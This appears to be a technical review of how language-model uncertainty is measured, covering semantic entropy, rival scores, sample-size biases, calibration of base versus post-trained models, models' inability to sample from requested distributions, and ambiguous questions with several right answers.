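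In these experiments, the AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. A temperature of 0.5 may work well for catching errors, but it is a bad choice for testing whether the model's own probabilities are calibrated, because it changes them. For example, if the model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%.

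In a *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues extended the method to post-trained models. They wanted to detect *confabulations*, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different answer. Semantic entropy isn't designed to catch errors that a model repeats in every sample. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google queries and school mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset had 400 test questions. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to measure the spread and one more at temperature 0.1 to grade.

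Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A method that shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether one of them is true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The researchers' main version of the score weights each class by the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled strings. Long sentences have low probabilities just because they contain many tokens, so the researchers averaged the log-probability per token, though they acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. A version that only counts the answers in each class, as in the 6–3–1 example, performed about as well and can be used with the many commercial models whose probabilities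 aren't available.

The count version can also handle longer texts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers then computed the entropy of those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

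These results show discrimination, in base models and post-trained models alike, but not calibration.

### Rival scores

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) also uses repeated samples, but it scores each sentence of one reply by how strongly the other replies fail to support it. The original experiment used 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several ways to compare a sentence with the other replies, including similarity of wording, question answering, entailment and a prompt to a language model. The prompt worked best but needed a lot of computing.

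In the 6–3–1 example, semantic entropy is 0.898 whichever city the model gives the user. A SelfCheckGPT score depends on the city, because four of the ten samples contradict Canberra but nine contradict Melbourne. This makes SelfCheckGPT more useful for judging one particular reply.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They used two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each dataset and, for most sampling methods, five samples per question. On the three datasets with open-ended questions, these were some of the average AUROCs:

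| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | Stated confidence and agreement under several prompts | 0.826 |
| Verbalized probability distribution | Stated probabilities for several answers, averaged over samples | 0.825 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Contradictions between one answer and the samples | 0.783 |
| Semantic entropy | Number of samples in each class | 0.761 |

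Semantic entropy ranked tenth of the eleven methods that measure only the variation among answers, but their scores were close, ranging from 0.756 to 0.783. Combining repeated sampling with the model's stated confidence gave the clearest gains, though no method was best in every setting.

Semantic entropy is at a particular disadvantage with five samples, because five answers can be grouped into classes in only seven ways, from all the same to all different. The score therefore has only seven possible values, and many questions tie. SelfCheckGPT averages degrees of contradiction, so it can separate questions that tie on semantic entropy. The models also reasoned before answering, and the theory guarantees nothing about the spread in that case.

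Semantic entropy is also limited as a guide to action because a score of 0.898 nats doesn't give the probability that an answer is right. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, convert such scores into probabilities with a small classifier. They train it on questions with known answers, giving it the scores and a record of whether the language model answered similar questions correctly. The resulting confidence was calibrated and ranked answers better than the original scores did. But the calibration comes from the known answers, so this result is not evidence that the language model was already calibrated.

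### What five, ten or fifty samples can show

A model that names Melbourne 10% of the time may not name it at all in ten attempts. Small samples miss rare answers, so the spread looks narrower than it is. The table assumes true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, except in the last column, where two answers are equally likely.

| Samples | Chance of never seeing the 10% answer | Average estimate of semantic entropy (true value 0.898) | Typical error in the share of the 60% answer | Average share of the leading answer when two are tied at 50% |
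|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.67 | 22 points | 69% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.78 | 15 points | 62% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.88 | 7 points | 56% |

According to *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025), the main part of the average error in the entropy estimate is −(s − 1)/(2n), where s is the number of possible classes and n is the number of samples. With three classes, this gives −0.2, −0.1 and −0.02 for 5, 10 and 50 samples, close to the errors in the table. The formula isn't useful when there are many classes. For a birthday spread evenly over 365 dates, the true entropy is 5.90 nats, but the estimate can be at most 2.30 with ten samples and 3.91 with fifty.

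Five samples can distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that rarely does, but they give little evidence of whether its confidence is 60% or 80%. Ten are reasonable for ranking questions by risk, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. But a semantic confidence of 60% from ten samples is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Even fifty samples leave an uncertainty of roughly 14 points either way on a single question. Calibration studies can tolerate more random error on each question because they average over many, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias.

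Estimating the chance that the next answer will be new can help reduce the bias in entropy. The method of Turing and Good, which estimates how much future text will state new facts, also works on answers. In the 6–3–1 example, one of the ten answers occurs only once, so the chance that the next answer will be new is about 10%. *SENECA* (2026) uses an estimate of this chance to correct entropy calculated from small samples. The correction cannot remove the bias completely, because no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution.

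Better estimates also seem to help detect wrong answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a corrected semantic entropy did this better than earlier versions, and that two estimates of the number of different meanings did better than many methods that are more complex. Kuhn and colleagues, by contrast, found that entropy worked better than the number of meanings. However, they counted only meanings that appeared in the samples, while at least one of the newer estimates also allows for meanings the samples missed.

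### Choosing and scoring on the same answers

The last column of the table shows a bias in semantic confidence in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer Canberra or Sydney. Ten samples will split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one city will lead by chance. The usual method picks the leading city and reports its share of the samples as confidence, which averages 62% when the true figure is 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore appear overconfident by 12 points on such questions.

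Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Wang and colleagues avoid it by using half of the samples to pick the most common answer and the other half to measure how often that answer occurs. Luck in the first half has no effect on the second, so when the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the average confidence is 50%, as it should be.

Splitting the sample introduces a smaller problem. If the model answers Canberra 55% of the time and Sydney 45%, Sydney will sometimes be the more common answer in the first half. The second half will then give an estimate of about 45%, which is correct for Sydney but pulls the average below Canberra's 55%. Halving the sample also makes each measurement noisier, so Wang and colleagues average over ten random splits.

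The researchers tried both methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, using three sets of hard questions and fifty samples per question. Splitting reduced the measured calibration error in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by 0.006 to 0.020. The effect was larger when the two leading answers were close. When the lead was about 9 percentage points, the theory predicted a difference of 0.047 between the methods, and the measured difference was 0.053 to 0.055.

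These models were overconfident, so any method that gives lower confidence will tend to reduce their measured error, whether or not the measurement is more accurate. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting brings the measured error closer to the true error when the leading answers are nearly tied. When the lead is somewhat larger, splitting overshoots and gives a less accurate measurement than the usual method. When the lead is very large, the two methods agree.

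Splitting reduced the errors by at most 0.02 and left errors of 0.17 to 0.67, so the winner's curse explains very little of these models' overconfidence at fifty samples. It would matter much more in a study that used five samples.

### What it costs

Generating ten samples as well as the user's answer takes eleven calls to the model instead of one. The calls can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait eleven times as long, but the generated text still costs about eleven times as much.

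Grouping the answers takes more computation. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues considered this extra computation small, since DeBERTa is much smaller than the models that write the answers. If a large language model compares the answers one pair at a time, grouping can take up to 90 further calls. Even a small classifier can be slow on a large experiment. In the work on *SENECA*, grouping the answers took about three days on an ordinary processor.

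Drawing fifty samples per question is practical in research but rarely for every question a user asks. Wang and colleagues needed more than a million answers from the five models for SimpleQA alone, which was one of their three question sets. To avoid repeated calls, some researchers train probes that predict semantic entropy from the model's activations in a single pass.

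## When does the spread match how often the model is right?

Nakkiran and colleagues drew fifty samples per question in more than 650 experiments, each combining one model, one set of questions and one style of answer. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and included base and post-trained versions. The four question sets were GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition math problems), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

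Every prompt opened with five solved examples that showed the model what kind of answer to write. In one, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The concise version gives only the total, 72. The sentence version puts the total in a full sentence, and the researchers varied the wording from example to example so that the model would phrase the same answer in different ways. The step-by-step version works out the sum before giving the total. The researchers used step-by-step prompts only for mathematics.

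They sampled at temperature 1. Their calibration error is roughly the average gap between semantic confidence and accuracy, smoothed over neighbouring levels of confidence.

| Model | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Concise or sentence | Calibrated on all four sets, with few exceptions |
| Base | Step by step | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Post-trained | Concise or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
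| Post-trained | Step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-8B was typical of base models, with a calibration error of at most 0.031 when it answered directly and 0.203 when it reasoned first. The post-trained version's errors ranged from 0.126 to 0.947, depending on the response style. An error of 0.947 looks suspicious because it requires almost total confidence and almost no right answers. The researchers noticed that Qwen models sometimes started reasoning when told to give only the answer. They filtered out long replies, but a formatting problem may still explain part of that figure.

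Base models were about as well calibrated when they answered in full sentences as when they answered in single words. This matters because the theory is about meanings, and a model that writes sentences divides its probability among many more strings. Base models were also calibrated on SimpleQA, although the theory does not guarantee this for questions chosen for their difficulty.

Measured confidence tends to be too high here because the same fifty samples both pick the leading answer and measure its share (the winner's curse). If a model spread its guesses for an unknown birthday evenly over 365 dates, its measured confidence would be about 4% instead of 0.27%. This bias could hide a few percentage points of underconfidence in the base models, but it could not make overconfident models look calibrated.

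### Why the weak models matter most

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not depend on accuracy. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because an accurate model can get a good calibration score much more easily than an inaccurate one.

Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 10 correctly. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, its confidence is 100% on every question. Its calibration error is then one minus its accuracy, which is 0.05 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. An inaccurate model can therefore reach a low error only if its answers vary on most questions, so that its confidence roughly matches its accuracy.

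Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This suggests that calibration is not a by-product of knowing the answers, because it would then be worst in the weakest models. They measured calibration from the spread of open-ended answers and found that it did not improve with model size. Earlier studies had found that it did, but they tested multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the letter the model picked.

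In a calibrated model, confidence must still rise and fall with accuracy, so a base model that gets 10% of questions right should have an average confidence near 10%. The result concerns only the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is unrelated to how much the model knows.

A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A weak model that gave every answer 10% confidence would have a low error if it were right 10% of the time. Nearly all the base models had small calibration errors, so there was little variation for accuracy to explain. The study also compared finished models, and didn't follow one model through training to see whether its calibration held steady as its knowledge grew. It used accuracy as a stand-in for size, data and computing power, which developers often do not disclose in full.

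### Can a model predict its own answers?

The theory also implies that calibration should fail when a base model cannot easily learn to predict its own answer distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with the small adapters described earlier.

They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained an adapter for each of the three answer styles on GSM8K. For the step-by-step style, the adapter had to produce the final answer straight away, without the reasoning. The researchers kept 2,000 questions out of training and measured the remaining gap on those:

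gap = adapter's average penalty on the model's answers − semantic entropy of those answers.

Suppose the original model answers 72 in 60% of samples and 36 in the other 40%. The semantic entropy is 0.673 nats, which is the lowest average penalty any prediction can have. An adapter that predicts an even split has an average penalty of 0.693, a gap of 0.020 above that minimum. One that gives 72 a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.984, a gap of 0.311.

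Among the 15 combinations, those with small gaps also had small calibration errors. The large gaps and errors came from the step-by-step prompts and from the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it answered in sentences.

That small model is the most informative case because it did no step-by-step reasoning, yet both its self-prediction and its calibration failed. Without it, the correlation could mean only that step-by-step answers are both hard to predict and badly calibrated, perhaps for unrelated reasons. But it is one point out of 15, from one family of models and one set of questions. A successful adapter also shows only that a little training can make the prediction available. The original network may not compute it explicitly.

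### How preference training narrows the spread

To see which part of post-training worsens the match between the spread and how often the model is right, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. Another team had made the second from it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies, and the third by training the second further with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

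The base model and the SFT version were both fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse. This fits the theory, because SFT keeps the token-by-token penalty of pretraining and DPO does not.

A small calculation shows why training for reward can narrow the spread. Take a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%. Let q be the probability the model gives to A. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6, as before. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer, its average reward is

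0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time. Semantic confidence is then 100% and accuracy is still 60%.

Someone who asks only once gains from this change. A model that samples A and B in proportion to their frequencies is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. The training therefore improves the single answer but destroys the information in the spread. In practice, developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, which should keep it from always giving the same answer. DPO compares replies instead of awarding points for correctness, so the calculation is only an analogy for DPO.

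Human and automatic raters can also push a model toward overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues on reward models, the networks that score replies during this kind of training. Many of these models gave higher scores to confident replies, whether or not the replies were correct.

The Mistral comparison covers only one model lineage, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The five commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested were also overconfident. However, no base versions are available for comparison and the questions were deliberately hard, so the overconfidence can't be attributed to post-training alone.

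According to the calculation above, the problem comes from the reward rather than from post-training in general. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward that depends on both whether an answer is correct and how well it agrees with the model's other samples. This reward is meant to change the answer distribution itself rather than teach the model to state a confidence.

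### What step-by-step reasoning does in base models

Reasoning worsened calibration even in base models, where no reward was involved. These models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of samples gave it.

A model might reason its way to the right total in 60% of samples and give many different wrong totals in the other 40%. The right total would then be the most common answer to nearly every question. Over 100 such questions, the most common answer would be right about 100 times, but semantic confidence would be only 60%, so the calibration error would be about 0.40.

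In this example, a user who asks once has a 60% chance of getting the right total, which equals the semantic confidence, so the spread is still accurate for a single answer. The calibration test shows a mismatch because it grades the answer that wins the vote, and voting removes errors that a single attempt would leave in. For a user who sees one answer, these models are less miscalibrated than the published calibration errors suggest.

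Under the theory, training doesn't correct this underconfidence because the network would have to predict, before it starts reasoning, which total will be largest. On a hard problem it usually can't, which is why reasoning helps. The adapters had the same problem because they had to produce directly an answer that the original model reached only after several steps.

When the same base models had to answer the same problems immediately, they were right less often, but their spread matched how often they were right. The problem is therefore not specific to mathematics.

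### Models trained to reason

Developers train most current models to reason before answering. Comparing such a model with an older one that doesn't cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in data, size and training. Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off without a change in weights.

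Althoubi asked the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions questions from five benchmarks, eight times each at temperature 0.6, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For example, if six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of them give the same answer while the other two each give a different one, then 12 of the 30 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, and the score is 0.4.

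With reasoning on, this score rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of different answers across the benchmark fell from 522 to 339. Models get fewer questions wrong when they reason, so part of the increase could have come from comparing different questions. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes made at least two errors, and the score still rose in all nine combinations that had enough questions.

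This does not contradict the weak pluralities of the base models, because Nakkiran and colleagues compared the leading answer's share with its accuracy, whereas Althoubi compared wrong answers with one another, in post-trained models. In Althoubi's experiments, reasoning made errors more uniform but also rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The net effect could be better or worse calibration, which Althoubi did not measure. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 also made answers agree more than they would have under the models' own probabilities, though both modes used the same temperature.

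Agreement remains informative in reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and factual questions. The researchers compared one answer to each question with 100 more from the same model. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, answers that agreed with more of the 100 were more often right.

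They then used agreement to correct an existing confidence score without an answer key. For example, if a model's token probabilities suggest 90% confidence on each of 100 questions, but a second answer matches the first on only 70 of them, the corrected confidence is 70%. Two answers per question are enough because the method averages agreement over many questions. The corrected scores were much better calibrated against the right answers. However, the correction can only be as good as the match between agreement and accuracy, which the method provides no way to check.

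*SupportCal* uses a model's own base version to recalibrate it, but Zollo and colleagues found that confidence taken from base models was badly calibrated for their reasoning models. This may be because a base model's uncertainty is about the answer the base model itself would give, and a long chain of reasoning may lead to a different one.

On hard science questions, even high agreement among a model's samples can be a weak sign that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed, whereas a calibrated model's would be wrong at most 20% of the time.

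Some of that agreement depended on the order of the options. Althoubi notes that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled. Students on a graduate course collected the data without recording the exact model versions, so the 48% is only a rough figure. Nakkiran and colleagues used open-ended questions, which have no options to shuffle.

### Models that cannot sample on request

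Other studies test the spread more directly by telling a model which distribution to produce. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and called each model 100 times. All the models nearly always answered "0" when the requested probability was below 50% and "1" when it was above. At a requested 45%, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls. Raising the temperature to 2 made almost no difference.

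The models could work out the right probabilities even without being given them. In one task, a fragment of genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. Five models correctly reasoned that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then chose B on nearly every call.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured this contrast between stating a distribution and following it. Their measure is the *total variation distance*, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities and halves the result:

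TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all the possible answers x.

The distance between the requested distribution and the model's distribution is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the model is asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but always answers A, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. This is also the share of its answers that would have to change to meet the request.

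The researchers gave GPT-4o five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70–30 split and three distributions over five options. They used eight kinds of prompt that asked for one sample per call, and made 200 calls for each prompt and target. Some prompts only stated the target, while others warned the model about its bias, showed it examples or walked it through a sampling procedure. The average distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across these prompts. Two further prompts asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 examples or as a set of probabilities, and the average distance for both was 0.03.

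A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average distance of 0.54 on these targets, so GPT-4o with the plainest prompt (0.52) was hardly sampling. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 over 200 draws by chance alone, so the descriptions were as close to the targets as could reasonably be expected.

The description task was much easier, however, because the prompt already contained the target and the model only had to repeat it in another form. The model also arranged the 20 items in nearly the same order every time, so the lists were not random draws. This part of the experiment shows only that a model can copy a distribution.

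A test with opinion surveys is more demanding, because the prompt did not contain the result. The researchers took 100 questions from American polls and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different imaginary respondents, one per call. The average distance from the real poll was 0.46. It was 0.22 when they asked the model once for the percentages. The model had some information about the variety of opinion that its separate answers did not show.

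Newer models have the same weakness, to varying degrees. Jang and colleagues repeated the main test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models. When the models gave one sample per call, the results missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while their lists of examples were never off by more than 0.05. When asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up 11% of its answers.

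Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the harder task of drawing numbers from 15 distributions found in statistics textbooks. When each number came from a separate call, with 1,000 calls per distribution, ten of the models failed on all 15. The test was strict, because 1,000 draws are enough to detect even small departures from the target. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, got better results from some larger models when they asked for many samples in one reply from simple distributions with a limited set of outcomes. But a model can see its earlier choices within a single reply, so success there is not evidence about the spread over separate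 calls.

### Do these failures matter for facts?

A model can be calibrated on facts even if it cannot sample from a requested distribution, such as a coin toss. The best evidence comes from base models. Jang and colleagues tested sampling in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B, and their average distance from the requested distribution was about 0.20. Each model missed both of the uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Nakkiran and colleagues included all three in their tests of calibration on facts, where base models did well.

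When a prompt requests specific probabilities, the model has to turn a stated 70% into a 70% probability for its next token. A factual question states no such target, so the spread comes from what the model did or did not learn in training. A post-trained model may also treat the request as a question with one best reply. If A is supposed to come up 70% of the time, "A" is a sensible guess at what the user wants to see, and a single conversation can't show that the model would say it every time. Jang and colleagues place factual recall outside the scope of their findings.

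Post-training pushes both kinds of spread in the same direction. In the three families, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from about 0.20 in the base models to 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 in the post-trained ones. This comparison was slightly unfair, because only the base models saw three examples before each request. A second experiment therefore used the same prompt throughout for two lineages and blended the weights of their base and tuned versions. The answers moved further from the requested distribution as the share of tuning increased. For Qwen2.5, the distance grew from 0.20 in the base version to 0.46 in the fully tuned one.

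Further training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on computer code had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model. Training that favours one best reply would explain both the coins that always land heads and the overconfidence about facts.

But the two problems appear at different stages. OLMo-2, a model family whose developers publish every step of its training, had a distance of 0.24 as a base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. SFT alone made sampling worse, but it left the Mistral model of Nakkiran and colleagues fairly well calibrated on facts. These were different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. One plausible explanation is that SFT preserves calibration mainly on material like its own examples, which contain plenty of factual answers and probably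 very few fair coin tosses.

The collapse in sampling can also be too severe to correct by raising the temperature. For the 70–30 target, GPT-4o's raw score for its preferred answer was 14.75 above the score for the alternative. A 70–30 split needs a difference of only 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the highest setting available is 2. The many scattered answers in the calibration studies suggest that post-trained models are often less extreme on factual questions.

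The survey result is more relevant to factual questions than the coin tosses are. If a post-trained model can report a variety of opinion that its own answers do not show, it might also retain some of the base model's uncertainty about facts after its samples have stopped varying. To test this, researchers could ask a post-trained model the same factual question fifty times, ask it once for the probability of each answer, and check which better matches the base model's spread and the actual accuracy. Jang and colleagues did not run this test. In Wang and Zhang's comparison of 24 methods, stated probabilities for several answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than semantic entropy did, but that result concerns discrimination, not calibration.

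## Does a wide spread mean ignorance or a question with several good answers?

In the poll experiment, a wide spread would have been correct if it matched the proportions in which Americans disagree. For a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data, a wide spread means that the model doesn't know the date. The calibration tests avoided this ambiguity by using questions with one right answer, but many ordinary questions have several.

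The question "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?" has two right answers, Elsa and Anna. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) counted the Wikipedia passages that support each answer and found 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. A model that names the princesses in these proportions is always right, yet its semantic entropy is 0.63 nats, close to the 0.69 of a model split evenly between Canberra and Sydney.

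### Why the answer distribution cannot settle it

To measure error on such questions, Tomov and colleagues compare the model's answer distribution, p, with a reference distribution, r, which holds the true frequency of each good answer. The model's average penalty then has two parts:

−Σ r(k) ln p(k) = −Σ r(k) ln r(k) + Σ r(k) ln [r(k) / p(k)], where each sum is over all answers k.

The first term on the right is the entropy of the reference distribution. It would remain even if the model were perfect, so it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero only if the model's distribution matches the reference exactly. Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic uncertainty.

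Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. If the true distribution is also 50/50, the first part of the penalty is 0.693 nats and the divergence is zero. If only A is right, the two values swap. The total penalty is the same in both cases, and a user sampling from the model would see A and B equally often either way. The table adds a second model that nearly always answers A.

| Model's answers | Semantic entropy | Divergence if A and B are equally good | Divergence if only A is right |
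|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.056 | 1.61 | 0.01 |

A model that spreads its probability across answers A and B has a larger error than a model that strongly favors A if only A is right, but a smaller error if both answers are good.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula applied to the answer distribution can reliably tell ignorance from a question with several good answers. For any distribution a model produces, the true distribution might match it exactly, making the divergence between them zero. Or the only right answer might be the one the model gives the lowest probability, making the divergence at least ln K, where K is the number of possible answers. More samples don't help, because they only measure the model's distribution more precisely.

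The spread is much more informative when each question has exactly one right answer. The divergence is then −ln p(right answer), so a wide spread means the divergence can't be zero. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.673 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 60%, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. A narrow spread doesn't guarantee a small divergence on any single question, but confident errors can't be common if the average divergence is low. Suppose the average is 0.5 nats, and the model is at least 99% confident on 60% of the questions. Each confident error has a divergence of at least −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, so such errors can make up at most 11% of all questions, which is 18% of the confident ones.

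### How the scores perform on ambiguous questions

To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known reference distributions. They took two existing sets of ambiguous questions, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched Wikipedia for passages that mention both the subject and a candidate answer, and had a language model check that each passage states the fact. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The new sets, MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two other large collections of text gave similar distributions.

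They tested base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, with 30 samples per question. Their measure, which resembles the AUROC, is the share of question pairs in which the question with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger divergence, so 0.5 is again chance. The ranges below cover all six models, except in the last row, which combines three models into one estimate and tests it against base and post-trained versions.

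| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse, though some scores on AmbigQA∗ were clearly above chance. One answer dominates the counts for many questions in that set, which makes it closer to an ordinary quiz.

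Disagreement among models fails as a sign of ignorance for the same reason the spread does. If one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and the third "oxygen", they disagree as much as three models can. Yet their average gives each answer a third of the probability, which is almost exactly right.

The problem was worse in larger models. Semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.93 with the 27-billion one, but its score on MAQA∗ fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the good answers, so a wide spread still indicates ignorance, while large models know most of them, so more of their remaining spread comes from the question having several good answers. If this explanation is right, semantic entropy will become less useful on ambiguous questions as models improve.

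A weakness of the benchmark is that it counts any departure from Wikipedia's frequencies as an error, even if every answer is right. It gives a missing answer a probability of 1%, so a model that always answers "Elsa" has a divergence of about 0.87 nats. A model that gives a wrong answer half the time to a question with one right answer has a lower divergence, 0.693. The weakness matters most for post-trained models, which gave nearly the same answer every time to most of these questions. It doesn't affect the proof, and the base models, whose answers did vary, also scored poorly.

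### Asking again with an answer in view

One way to tell ignorance from a question with several good answers is to collect something other than single answers. *Chained queries* give the model one answer to the question and then ask the question again.

Suppose a model knows that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For the first toss of either coin, it should predict heads with 50% probability. No further information can improve that prediction for the fair coin, which is why *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. But one toss of the second coin shows whether it has two heads or two tails, so the model can then predict every later toss with certainty.

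The *mutual information* between two answers measures how much the first tells us about the second:

I = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], summed over all pairs of answers a and b.

For the fair coin, each of the four pairs has a probability of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. Every logarithm is ln 1, so the mutual information is zero. For the other coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 1/2, and the mixed pairs never occur. The sum is

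½ ln (½ ÷ ¼) + ½ ln (½ ÷ ¼) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats.

The same reasoning applies to facts. If a model is unsure whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, an answer of "Canberra" from a reliable source should resolve its uncertainty. For the *Frozen* question, one writer's choice of Elsa gives almost no information about which princess another writer would name, so the split should stay at 67–33.

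Less extreme cases are harder to detect. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and the model considers either side equally likely to be the favored one. After one head, the probability of a second is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the mutual information between the two tosses is only 0.066 nats. The divergence between the true 80–20 split and the model's 50–50 prediction for the first toss is 0.193 nats. The mutual information between two answers can therefore understate the model's ignorance, because one extra toss provides only part of the missing information.

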